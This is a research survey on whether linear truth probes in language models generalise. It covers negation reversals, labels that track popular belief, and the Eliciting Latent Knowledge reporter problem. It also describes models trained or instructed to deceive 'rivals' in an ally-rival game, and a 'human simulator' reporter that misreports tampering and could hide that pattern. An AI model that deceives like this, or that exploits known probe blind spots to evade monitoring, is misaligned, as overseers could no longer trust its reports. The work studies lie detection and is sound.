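The researchers worry most about failures that nobody notices. In their experiments, they could tell from held-out labels when a method had followed a professor's opinion or a claim's political leaning. They would have no such labels if they used the same method to find out whether AI systems were breaking the law in ways people couldn't detect, and the probe could fail at this while its accuracy on easy questions stayed perfect.

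## Whether a direction fixed on one kind of statement holds for others

A probe can fail on statements no harder than the ones it learned from. Adding the word "not" to a statement is sometimes enough to make the probe fail. Researchers usually have trusted answers for only a few kinds of statement, so they have to assume that the direction and sign these anchors determine also hold for other kinds.

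### Probes that reverse on negated statements

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) trained probes, which were small neural networks, to tell true statements from false ones using the activations of LLaMA 30B. The training statements were affirmative, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya". They tested each probe on a topic left out of its training, and then on negated statements about that topic. The ranges in the table cover three layers near the model's output.

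| Topic left out | Affirmative statements | Negated statements | Negated statements, after more training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

Guessing would give about 50%, so most of these probes did worse than chance on negated statements. For the last column, Levinstein and Herrmann added the affirmative versions of the test statements to the training set, along with negated statements about the other topic. Even then, the probes did only slightly better than guessing. They conclude that the probes had learned some feature that matches truth in the training set but not more generally.

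### A truth direction and a direction that flips

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain this failure with two directions. They approximate the activations for a statement as

$$a \approx \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average activation for statements of the same topic and form, $\tau$ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and $p$ is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Going from false to true always shifts the activations in the direction of $t_G$, the general truth direction. It also shifts them along $t_P$, the polarity-sensitive direction, forward for affirmative statements and backward for negated ones.

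| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | $t_G + t_P$ | $-t_G - t_P$ |
| Negated | $t_G - t_P$ | $-t_G + t_P$ |

Suppose $t_G$ and $t_P$ are at right angles and have lengths 1 and 2. If all the anchors are affirmative, the difference between the average true and false activations points along (1, 2). A probe using that direction ranks false negated statements above true ones.

| Statement | Truth | Position | Score along (1, 2) | Score along (1, 0) |
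|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats are mammals | True | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| Iron is a gas | False | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| Iron is not a gas | True | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
| Cats are not mammals | False | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

More affirmative anchors would not reveal the problem, because any direction $(1, c)$ with $c$ above −0.5, including (1, 2), classifies every affirmative statement correctly. Labeling "Iron is not a gas" as true adds the requirement that $c$ be below 0.5, so this single label rules out (1, 2).

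Real probes make other errors too, so one label is rarely conclusive. To tell a probe that is 80% accurate on negated statements from one that is 40% accurate, a researcher could label 15 such statements and accept the probe only if it gets at least ten right. This test would reject the good probe about 6% of the time and accept the bad one about 3% of the time.

Repairing a probe can take more negated anchors than exposing the fault. If a share $s$ of the anchors is affirmative, and half the statements of each form are true, the difference of averages points along $t_G + (2s-1)t_P$. In the example, negated statements get the right sign only if $s$ is below 62.5%, so 70 affirmative anchors and 30 negated ones would still leave them reversed. This may partly explain why the additional training helped so little in Levinstein and Herrmann's experiment. For the test on scientific facts, their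 training set contained 550 negated statements and more than 16,000 affirmative ones. However, their probes were neural networks, so the formula is only a rough guide.

Bürger and colleagues trained on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements. Using LLaMA3-8B, they left out one of six topics at a time and tested on that topic's affirmative and negated statements. Their method, which uses $t_G$, was 93.9% accurate, compared with 94.5% for logistic regression and 82.3% for CCS. On statements joined by "and" or "or", which were not in the training set, their method was 75.1% accurate, logistic regression 70.2% and CCS 69.7%.

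The method also adjusts the cut-off between true and false for negation and statement length. A direction may still rank new statements correctly when the old cut-off no longer separates true from false. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so it would not reveal this problem.

### How unlabelled pairs affect which direction a search finds

Pairing a statement with its own negation can rule out $t_P$ without any labels. The two statements differ in both truth and form, so $\tau$ and $p$ both change sign and their product stays the same. After mean subtraction, the pair therefore has opposite values along $t_G$ but the same value along $t_P$. CCS requires the two scores to add up to one, which favours $t_G$.

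The two statements in every pair also differ by the word "not", and mean subtraction may not hide this difference completely. When Levinstein and Herrmann trained CCS on such pairs, its accuracy was only 50–57%. In the last layer, affirmative statements scored 0.97 on average and negated ones 0.04, so the probe was mostly detecting negation. The probes they reported on were neural networks, which can use differences that remain after the averages match. This may help explain why Bürger and colleagues got better results from CCS with similar pairs, although the models and layers also differed.

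Pairing statements of the same form can have the opposite effect. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) uses pairs such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet", and finds the direction that accounts for most of the differences within them. Only the last step, setting the direction's sign, requires knowing which statement in a pair is true. With both affirmative and negated pairs, the direction found in Qwen2.5-1.5B had a cosine of 0.96 with $t_P$ and only 0.16 with $t_G$. Setting its sign with an affirmative anchor would swap the true and false labels on negated statements.

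In the same model, a direction learned from affirmative statements almost completely reversed its ranking of true and false statements when they were negated. On facts left out of training, its AUROC was 0.981 on affirmative statements and 0.079 on negated ones. The general direction, learned from both forms, reached 0.954 on the negated statements.

### How layers and models affect negation

The account of the two directions also suggests where in a network the reversal should occur. For a probe based on the difference of averages from affirmative anchors, the gap between true and false negated statements is proportional to

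$$(t_G + t_P)^\top(t_G - t_P) = \|t_G\|^2 - \|t_P\|^2.$$

The probe ranks negated statements backwards if $t_P$ is longer than $t_G$, and correctly if it is shorter.

Poulis and colleagues measured the strength of both directions across the layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At layer 7, $t_P$ explained about 38% of the truth-related variation and $t_G$ about 10%. At layer 12, each explained about 33%, and by layer 16 $t_G$ was stronger. They also trained probes on affirmative statements about cities and tested them on negated ones. In layers 4 to 10, the probes were nearly perfect on affirmative statements, but their AUROC on negated statements was close to zero. By the middle layers, the probes worked on both.

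Bürger and colleagues used layer 12 of a similar model. Poulis and colleagues therefore argue that the two-direction structure Bürger and colleagues found reflects a stage in the model's processing rather than a universal property of truth directions.

Bao and colleagues emphasise the model instead. They trained probes on affirmative statements about each of six topics and tested them on negations of the same statements, so the training and test sets covered the same facts.

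| Model | Topics with an AUROC above 0.5 |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruct | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruct | 6 of 6 |

Bao and colleagues conclude that more capable models represent truth more consistently, and that the failures come from the models rather than the probes. But an AUROC just above 0.5 is hardly better than guessing, so these counts don't show that the probes were useful. They also tested only one layer per model. For Llama-3.1-8B they used layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues later found the two directions about equally strong in the instruct version, so a deeper layer might have given better results.

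The choice of layer can't explain every failure, though. Levinstein and Herrmann tested the last, fourth-from-last and eighth-from-last layers of LLaMA 30B, and most of their probes still ranked negated statements backwards. LLaMA 30B is an older model, so this result is compatible with Bao and colleagues' explanation. Testing every layer of many models with the same probes would separate the effect of the layer from that of the model.

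Negation is easy to detect. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* reports that probes in the middle layers detected negation in sentences with perfect accuracy and transferred well between most pairs of the four languages tested. It is harder to find a truth direction that doesn't depend on negation.

### Transfer between subjects and kinds of truth

Ying and colleagues tested transfer across greater differences in subject matter, using statements about five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds, and ethical judgements. On Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others. For example, a probe trained on definitions reached an AUROC of 0.99 on facts about the world. This is good evidence for a shared direction, because the probes were trained without labelled examples of the kind they were tested on.

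However, the dataset is a weak test of negation. Ying and colleagues made most of the false statements by altering true ones, sometimes by adding "not", so the dataset probably contains few true negated statements. The probes also failed on two kinds of lying, with an AUROC of about 0.55. *Did you lie* reports sharp drops in performance on lies that researchers had trained models to tell.

A probe trained on all the datasets together, including the lies, worked on each of them. Ying and colleagues take this as evidence that a general direction exists even when probes trained on one dataset fail to find it. But the test examples came from the same datasets as the training examples, and a combination of unrelated directions could also pass this test. Suppose each of five topics has its own truth direction, at right angles to the others, and that true statements average +1 and false statements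 −1 along their topic's direction. If random variation along each direction has a standard deviation of 0.25, a probe for one topic is almost perfect on that topic, and the sum of all five directions is 96% accurate on every topic. But the sum of only four would be no better than chance on the fifth topic, so leaving a topic out of training and testing on it is a stronger test.

To separate general directions from specialised ones, Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all the datasets together, removed its direction from the activations, and repeated this several times. The first direction was 85% to 100% accurate, depending on the dataset. They then removed directions shared by smaller groups of datasets and trained probes on individual datasets. Each of these probes still worked well on its own dataset but was near chance on the others.

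Comparing probes by the angle between them can be misleading, because activations hardly vary along most of their thousands of dimensions. Ying and colleagues therefore weight each dimension by how much the test data vary along it:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}.$$

Here $w_A$ and $w_B$ are the probes' weights and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the test data. This measure equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on those data. It accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. Two nearly perpendicular probes may therefore give similar answers, so the angle alone is poor evidence that two subjects have different truth directions.

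Vicidomini's results on mixed material raise a similar question. The table compares the dominant direction in Qwen2.5-1.5B with logistic regression trained on labels, both tested on held-out pairs.

| Material | Dominant direction | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| 45 pairs of common facts | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| 250 pairs from CounterFact, a set of factual statements | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| 250 pairs from CounterFact and TruthfulQA | 0.64 | 0.84 |

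Logistic regression scores statements along a single direction, and it did almost as well on the mixture of the two sources as on CounterFact alone. A single direction could therefore serve both sources, though not the direction along which the pairs differed most. This weakens Vicidomini's argument that a single direction captures less of the truth signal when the material is mixed.

Vicidomini also found a separate truth direction for each of 33 relations, such as a person's native language or a product's manufacturer, in 14 models with up to about three billion parameters. In some groups of three relations, at least two of the directions point partly opposite ways no matter which end of each is labeled true. Such groups made up 1.7% of the total in Gemma-2-2b-it and 30.5% in OLMo-2-1B; random directions would give about 50%. Only 13 of the 33 directions separated true from false statements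 reasonably well in OLMo, compared with 29 in Gemma, so some of the apparent conflict may be noise from facts the model hasn't learned.

Probes can also transfer well from quite different material. Poulis and colleagues found that probes trained on one-step arithmetic had an average AUROC of 0.96 on simple facts about cities. Bao and colleagues found that probes trained on simple factual statements generally did better on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, than probes trained on MMLU itself. Clear statements may therefore be better anchors than labelled examples of the target task.

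A probe can transfer usefully to a new kind of statement and still accept many wrong answers. Bao and colleagues applied one of their probes to trivia answers from Llama-3.1-8B, 55% of which were correct. The probe accepted 80% of the answers, and 64% of those were correct. That works out to accepting about 93% of the correct answers and about 65% of the wrong ones.

The prompt can matter as much as the subject of the statement. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before simple factual statements and "Answer:" after them, the truth direction became almost perpendicular to the one for the statements alone. Adding only the question changed the direction little. In some layers, probes trained on the statements alone did much worse with the full prompt. *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (Ichmoukhamedov and Martens, 2025) found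 that truth directions transferred well between short conversations that ended on a lie, but poorly in other cases.

### One shared direction or a range

These results support two readings. The first is that models have a shared truth direction that is easier to find in more capable models and at the right layers. The improvement with depth in Poulis and colleagues' experiments supports this, as does the successful transfer to topics left out of training. The second is that models have a range of truth directions, from general ones to ones that work for a single subject. The specialised directions that Ying and colleagues isolated are direct evidence for this. Bürger and colleagues also found that true and false statements about cities remained separable after they removed both $t_G$ and $t_P$.

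The readings are compatible, because a model can have both a general direction and specialised ones, but they lead to different expectations for anchors on a single topic. A probe trained with such anchors will mostly recover the shared direction if that direction dominates, but if specialised directions are about as strong, it will mix them in and may fail on other topics. For simple facts in capable models, the evidence favours a shared direction that transfers well. The evidence is much weaker for tasks such as counting or multi-step arithmetic, where probes trained on easier statements often fail.

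### Spreading a fixed number of anchors

Suppose a researcher has a probe that is 70% accurate on each of 20 topics when its sign is right, and can get only 100 labels, five per topic. If all topics share a sign, pooling all the labels is the best way to choose it. If some topics are reversed, the researcher could choose a separate sign for each topic, or use the shared sign except where at least four of a topic's five labels disagree with it. The table shows the expected share of topics given the wrong sign.

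| Share of topics that are reversed | One sign for all | Separate signs | One sign with exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 16% | 3% |
| 5% | 5% | 16% | 5% |
| 10% | 10% | 16% | 8% |
| 20% | 20% | 16% | 12% |

Choosing a sign separately for each topic works best only if more than about 30% of the topics are reversed. With 25 labels per topic, the separately chosen signs would be wrong for less than 2% of topics, so the researcher would have little reason to assume a shared sign.

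Specialised directions create a problem that needs more labels, because a probe may be at chance on a new topic instead of reversed. Changing the sign would not help, and it takes about 60 labels to tell 70% accuracy from 50% with a 5% chance of error either way. Checking every topic this way would use up the labels available in most projects. If the specialised directions matter, it is probably better to spread a few anchors across many topics when training the probe, and keep a larger number for testing it on one or two held-out topics.

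Covering different forms of statement takes fewer new labels. Someone who knows that "Iron is a gas" is false also knows that "Iron is not a gas" is true, so each affirmative anchor provides a negated one without a new label. Using both gives an equal split on every topic, which removes $t_P$ from the difference of averages. Joined statements are a lower priority because Bürger and colleagues found that adding negated statements to the training set also improved results on "and" and "or", while adding joined statements helped only slightly.

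One labelled statement provides activations at every layer, so the labelling budget doesn't have to be divided among layers. But choosing the best layer using a few labels inflates the result. Vicidomini randomly swapped the true and false labels within the 45 pairs of common facts and repeated the whole procedure, including the choice of layer. The average AUROC was 0.59, instead of the 0.5 expected by chance. Accuracy on affirmative statements is also a poor guide for choosing a layer, because in some layers Poulis and colleagues' probes were nearly perfect on affirmative statements but reversed true and false on negated ones. A researcher could choose a layer where probes trained on affirmative anchors also work on negated anchors, and then test the result on statements not used to choose the layer.

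For topics without trusted answers, one can train two probes on different sets of anchor topics and compare their scores on the new topic. If the scores are uncorrelated, at most one of the probes tracks truth well there. A high correlation is less informative, because both probes may be using the same wrong feature.

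## When the anchors fit truth and something else equally well

Two properties that agree on every training example are aliased, and training can't show which of them a probe has learned. For example, true statements that most people believe and false statements that most people reject fit "true" and "widely believed" equally well, and adding more of them doesn't help. Even two probes trained on different anchors can learn the same wrong feature if it matches truth in both sets. Only anchors on which the two properties disagree can separate them, and these are often the hardest to get.

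### Two reporters with the same training loss

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, works out what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. Another part, the reporter, uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions, such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People train the reporter on cases simple enough that they can be sure of the answer.

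Two different reporters would do perfectly in this training. The direct translator converts what the predictor represents about the vault into human terms, while the human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and the actions. If a thief visibly carries off the diamond, both report that it is gone. If a thief swaps it for a convincing fake, the direct translator reports the theft, but the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe. Nobody can correctly label that case for the training set, because the fake would fool the labellers too.

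Both reporters have the same training loss when the labels are correct, but mistakes in the labels give the human simulator a lower loss because it reproduces them. Christiano and colleagues think direct translation may well be the more natural solution for training to find, but they want a method that works even if it isn't.

They also consider richer training data, in which a person devises a trick that would fool other people and then labels the result, knowing what really happened. This rules out a reporter that simulates an ordinary observer, but not one that simulates the most thorough observer possible, who checks for every trick a human could think of. AI assistants could help people understand more, but the predictor may have learned some things with little computation that would take far more to explain to anyone. The aliasing remains as long as the predictor represents something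 that the best-informed labeller doesn't know.

### The ally-rival game

The vault is a thought experiment, but Jayabahu's experiments use a game with the same structure. A model should tell an ally the truth about a secret bit and tell a rival the opposite. Unlike in the vault, the researcher knows the right label on every trial.

In the main version, the prompt states the value of an access flag, such as 1. The user claims to be an ally or a rival, asks for the flag's value, and supplies a code for the answer, such as L for 0 and K for 1. The code changes from trial to trial. Each trial has four labels, which the table shows for two prompts that differ only in the word "ally" or "rival".

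| Label | Ally | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Truth: the secret bit | 1 | 1 |
| Prescribed answer: what the task calls for | 1 | 0 |
| Letter that expresses the prescribed answer | K | L |
| The model's actual answer | depends on the model | depends on the model |

On ally trials, the truth and the prescribed answer are always the same. A researcher who trains a probe for truth on these trials therefore gives it exactly the same labels as one who trains a probe for the prescribed answer. Both end up with the same probe. On rival trials the two labels are always opposite, which fixes how the probe's two scores are related. For a score $s$ and a label $y$, let $s_1$ and $s_0$ be the scores of random trials labelled 1 and 0. The AUROC is

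$$A(s, y) = P(s_1 > s_0) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_1 = s_0).$$

Reversing every label swaps $s_1$ and $s_0$, so

$$A(s, y) + A(s, 1-y) = P(s_1 > s_0) + P(s_0 > s_1) + P(s_1 = s_0) = 1.$$

A probe that scores 0.006 for truth on rival trials therefore scores 0.994 for the prescribed answer. We would expect a truth score near zero if the probe had learned the prescribed answer, so the score doesn't show that the model has stopped representing the truth.

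Jayabahu compared probes trained only on ally trials with probes trained on both ally and rival trials. The table shows their last-layer AUROC for truth on new rival trials.

| Model | False answers to rivals | Trained on allies only | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, rewarded for deceiving rivals | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded for deceiving rivals | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
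| Qwen2.5-14B, instructed to deceive rivals | 94% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, second training run | 47% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, rewarded for deceiving rivals | 54% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The first row averages three training runs. In the last two rows, the models had learned to give every rival the same answer whatever the bit was, so about half of those answers were false. Probes trained on allies mostly still ranked these models' rival trials correctly. Under aliasing, the anchors can't determine which property a probe follows, and here the probes sometimes followed truth and sometimes the other property. This could change between layers of the same model. In one of the Gemma runs, the ally-trained probe worked through layer 16 and reversed only in the later layers.

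Training on both kinds of trial changed more than the probe's sign. Truth is the exclusive-or of the prescribed answer and whether the user was a rival, and a linear probe can't compute an exclusive-or from its two inputs, so a probe that responded only to those two properties couldn't have succeeded.

However, the second probe also had more training examples, about 700 compared with about 350 for the first, and some of the extra ones were rival trials labelled with the truth. Jayabahu didn't compare training sets of equal size, so the results show that the bit was still readable, but not how much of the improvement came from separating the labels. Someone monitoring a model that nobody has yet caught lying may also have no labelled lies to train on.

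A more serious limitation is that the prompt states the bit, so the probe may be detecting a copy of the prompt rather than something the model worked out. In a version where the model had to infer the bit by comparing two queues, a probe trained on both kinds of trial stayed at chance through layer 16 of Gemma-2-9B and then rose to 1.000, whereas a stated bit was readable by layer 4. The delay is evidence against simple copying, but no model reliably deceived rivals in this version, so it doesn't reproduce the main result.

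### Perfect validation scores on aliased anchors

Researchers often check a probe on held-out labelled examples, but this can't reveal the problem if those examples come from the same aliased set. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B the same game with 15 wordings of the instruction to deceive rivals. Jayabahu trained one probe on ally trials under a reference wording and kept it fixed, and also trained a new probe for each of the other 14 wordings on that wording's ally trials.

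The new probes' AUROC for truth on rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, while the fixed probe's ranged from 0.875 to 1.000. On one wording, both probes classified every held-out ally trial correctly, but on the same rival trials the new probe scored 0.080 and the fixed probe scored 0.986. Someone who saw only the new probes' scores might have concluded that some wordings made the model hide the truth.

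A fixed probe isn't always better than a retrained one. When Jayabahu applied a probe trained on stated bits to inferred bits in a reward-trained Gemma model, its AUROC fell to 0.282, while new probes trained on the inferred bits reached 1.000. Reporting both scores helps show whether a change comes from the model's activations or from retraining the probe.

### Labels that repeat people's mistakes

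Every label in the game is right, but people's labels are sometimes wrong, and they tend to be wrong about the same things. *HalluLens* (2025) reports some wrong or outdated reference answers even in TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions.

There is some evidence that probes score popular falsehoods higher than other false statements. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested a truth probe on claims that people once believed, such as the claim that a "luminiferous aether" carries light. On a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1, these claims scored 0.43 in a Llama 3.3 70B model trained to play historical figures. That training had raised the score by only 0.05, so it was apparently about 0.38 beforehand. Another possible explanation for the high score is that the claims are more complicated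 than the simple facts the probe learned from.

A second comparison controls for subject matter. For each figure, the researchers wrote false statements that the figure would have believed and others on the same topics that the figure would have rejected. For all 15 figures, prompting the model to play the figure lowered the truth scores of the rejected statements more than those of the believed ones. Both groups are false, so the probe responds to something besides truth, such as what the figure would endorse. Sturgeon and colleagues note that the probe may track how likely or coherent a statement is.

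Suppose a researcher has to choose between two candidate features, one that tracks truth and one that tracks popular belief. They disagree on a share $d$ of questions, and on those questions the labels follow popular belief with probability $q$. All the other labels are right. Truth then matches the labels more often than popular belief does by

$$d(1 - 2q),$$

which is negative if $q$ is above one half. If errors instead fall at random on a share $e$ of all questions, the difference is $d(1 - 2e)$. This stays positive as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong.

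For example, suppose the candidates disagree on 4% of questions, and three quarters of the labels on those questions follow popular belief. If all the other labels are correct, only 3% of labels are wrong, but popular belief matches 99% of them and truth matches 97%. If the same 3% of errors were spread at random across all questions, truth would still match 97%, but popular belief would match only 93%. The table shows how often a researcher would choose popular belief by keeping the candidate that matches more labels and tossing a coin for ties.

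| Number of labels | Random errors | Errors that follow popular belief |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 20% | 67% |
| 100 | 2% | 84% |
| 1,000 | under 0.1% | over 99.9% |

Collecting more labels corrects random errors, but if the errors are systematic, it favors the wrong candidate more strongly. Checking the labels' overall accuracy would give little warning, because 97% sounds very good. A method that labels only the questions where the candidates disagree would reach the wrong answer even faster, because three quarters of its labels would be wrong. Those few labels need to come from a better source, such as a specialist or a direct measurement.

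Models trained on another model's labels have a similar problem. *Trust Functions* (2026) cites theoretical work in which a student model inherits its teacher's systematic mistakes unless the structure of the data lets the student correct them.

### When true answers are also likely or obedient

Anchors can all be correct and still fit another property as well as they fit truth. Language models usually assign higher probability to true statements than to false ones, and they are trained to treat honest answers as what people want. Truth, likelihood and compliance with instructions therefore tend to coincide in ordinary labelled examples.

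*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* tests probes on examples where these properties conflict with truth. In the likelihood test, the prompt contains wrong answers and a scoring rule that rewards them, which makes another wrong answer more likely than the right one. In the compliance test, a prompt might ask for $7 + 6$ in square brackets, and the probe must rank "(13)" above "[11]". The third test gives a character a private false belief, such as that $7 \times 6 = 13$, without requiring the character to express it.

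Another test uses answers that models gave while playing characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Each false answer and its correct counterpart follow the same character description, so a probe can't succeed by recognising the description. The table gives the AUROC of some of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B.

| What the probe learned from | Likelihood | Character's belief | Compliance | Role-play answers |
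|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false facts, stated in a chat | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 | 0.885 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 | 0.328 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 | 0.901 |
| Honest and deceptive role-play scenarios | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 | 0.819 |
| One contrast pair, "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 | 0.325 |

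Every earlier probe failed at least one of the first three tests. All but one scored below 0.4 on compliance, so they ranked a wrong answer that followed the instruction above a right answer that didn't more often than not. The remaining probe scored 0.956 on compliance but 0.000 on the character's belief.

Using more anchors doesn't fix this. The probe in the third row was trained on the largest dataset, with nearly 130,000 replies, and had the lowest compliance score. The replies in each training pair shared a prompt, so the prompt's wording couldn't reveal the answer, but this didn't separate truth from compliance.

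### Anchors that the model already endorses

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* discards questions that the model gets wrong when it answers as its ordinary assistant. This makes sense for detecting lies, and the right answers to the remaining questions are likely to be somewhere in the model's activations. But truth and the model's own judgement agree on all of those questions.

Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, studied wrong answers that a model judged correct and right answers that it judged wrong. Four models with up to 14 billion parameters answered mathematics problems and questions about film actors several times, then judged whether their answers were correct. Lu kept questions for which a model had given both a right and a wrong answer and was confident in its judgement of each.

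A simplified version of Lu's account shows what can happen. Let $o$ be 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, let $s$ be 1 if the model endorses the answer and −1 if it rejects it, and suppose the activations are roughly $o\,t + s\,j$. If $o$ and $s$ agree on every anchor, the difference of averages points along $t + j$. Along that direction, a wrong answer that the model endorses scores higher than a right answer it rejects by

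$$2(t + j)^\top(j - t) = 2\left(\|j\|^2 - \|t\|^2\right).$$

The probe therefore follows the model's judgement whenever $j$ is longer than $t$. Similarly, probes trained on affirmative statements can reverse their predictions on negated ones.

Lu took the difference between the average activations for right and wrong answers in one subject and tested it on the other. In all eight comparisons, it tended to rank wrong answers that were endorsed above right answers that were rejected, with AUROCs from 0.567 to 0.874. The training data included some answers of both kinds, but too few to change the outcome.

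Giving all four combinations of correctness and judgement equal weight did not isolate $t$, although it should have. On conflict cases from the other subject, the resulting direction still ranked right answers below wrong ones (AUROC 0.167 to 0.441). Within a single subject, it beat chance in only one of eight tests. Separating two properties in the anchors therefore doesn't guarantee that a probe can find the intended one. A model that is confidently wrong may not represent the right answer at all.

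Lu selected these cases for conflict, so they don't show how often correctness probes fail in ordinary use. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) suggests that probes trained on true and false statements may capture what a model believes, and finds that their readings help predict whether it will retract an answer. This would make the probes useful for learning what a model believes, but in Lu's experiments the belief was whatever the model reported when asked, so the probe added little to asking directly.

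### Designing anchors that separate rivals

If researchers can name the other property that fits the anchors, they can build anchors on which it differs from truth. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* does this by adding "forced-opposite" questions to ordinary affirmative and negated facts. For these questions, the model is instructed to always give the wrong answer. The researchers insert both answers and label each by whether it is factually correct. The wrong answer now follows the instruction and is also far more likely, receiving over 99% of the two answers' combined probability.

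These questions made up a third of the training set. The resulting probe scored 1.000 on all three tests of rival properties and 0.976 on the role-play answers. The perfect scores for likelihood and compliance are unsurprising, because the training set separated both from truth. The role-play result is better evidence, because the probe had seen no such characters in training. It also always scored at least 0.900 on the role-play answers on two Gemma models.

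The method requires questions whose answers are known for certain, and staged situations where a false answer is likely. Lies told on instruction may differ from lies a model tells without being told to. As with negated statements, a few of these anchors may be enough to expose a bad probe, but training a good one can take many more.

Building every combination by hand quickly becomes impractical. Crossing truth with three yes-or-no rivals takes 16 kinds of anchor, and with ten rivals it takes 2,048. Randomising the rivals takes much less work. Assigning a property by coin toss in 400 anchors typically leaves its correlation with truth at only about 0.05, however many other properties vary. The changing letter codes in the ally-rival game work this way.

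Researchers can randomise only what they can set freely, such as letters, names or the opinions of characters in the prompt, and they can't set whether people believe that iron is a metal. Random codes also made the game harder to learn. Under the original reward scheme, only one of four model families learned to answer allies truthfully and deceive rivals.

The codes can hide other problems. The two models that gave every rival the same answer passed a check for fixed letters, because the changing code made them use both letters about equally often. Their behaviour became clear only when Jayabahu calculated the rate of false answers separately for each value of the bit.

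Testing on new contexts can reveal rivals that the training anchors did not rule out. In the inferred-bit game, a probe trained on two of four prompt templates recovered the bit in the other two with an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.98 in the later layers. All four templates required the same kind of comparison, though, so the result is little evidence about other inferences. Each test context also needs its own trusted labels, and a researcher who then trains on those labels needs another context for the next test.

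### Rivals that nobody has thought of

Researchers can separate truth only from rivals they have thought of. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, the probe based on "Did you lie?" was almost perfect on all three tests of named rivals on Gemma 4 31B, but its AUROC on the role-play answers was 0.171. Some other property must have caused these errors, and the researchers expect that many more such properties remain to be found.

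One reply is that ruling out the most prominent rivals may be enough. Probes that go wrong tend to follow something conspicuous, as when Farquhar and colleagues' unsupervised probes followed the opinion of a character called Alice. Researchers are also most likely to notice conspicuous features. The forced-opposite anchors' success on role-play supports this reply, because they separated truth from only two rivals and didn't include role-play. But a rival can be hard to remove even when researchers know about it. Canavan and colleagues knew which features competed with truth in their datasets, yet combining several methods only partly prevented the damage.

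The reply is convincing for rivals such as likelihood or obedience, which differ from truth in cases people can check, but it doesn't work for the human simulator. Well-informed people's beliefs match the truth on every question they can label correctly, so no set of their correct labels will distinguish the two. Old misconceptions can help distinguish truth from what people used to believe, but not from what experts believe today.

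A rival might still be detectable without labels. Christiano and colleagues describe a case in which an innocent-looking action makes tampering with the camera much more likely, and only the predictor represents the connection. After that action, there is a 49% chance of tampering and, independently, a 1% chance that the diamond is safe, so the camera shows a diamond about half the time. A person who saw these videos would have no reason to favour either explanation. The human simulator therefore reports tampering in 25% of cases and a safe diamond in 25%, but both together in only 0.5%, compared with about 6% if the two reports were independent. A direct translator wouldn't produce this negative correlation, so training could penalise it. They also explain how a more elaborate reporter could adjust its answers to hide the pattern.

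The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which produced the report, later looked for methods that don't depend on naming the rival. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* describes relying only on the fact that tampering produces a good-looking video through a different mechanism from the usual one. The anomaly detector that picked out Bob's hard questions in the quirky models takes a similar approach. It needed no list of Bob's possible mistakes, but it did need examples of normal behaviour.
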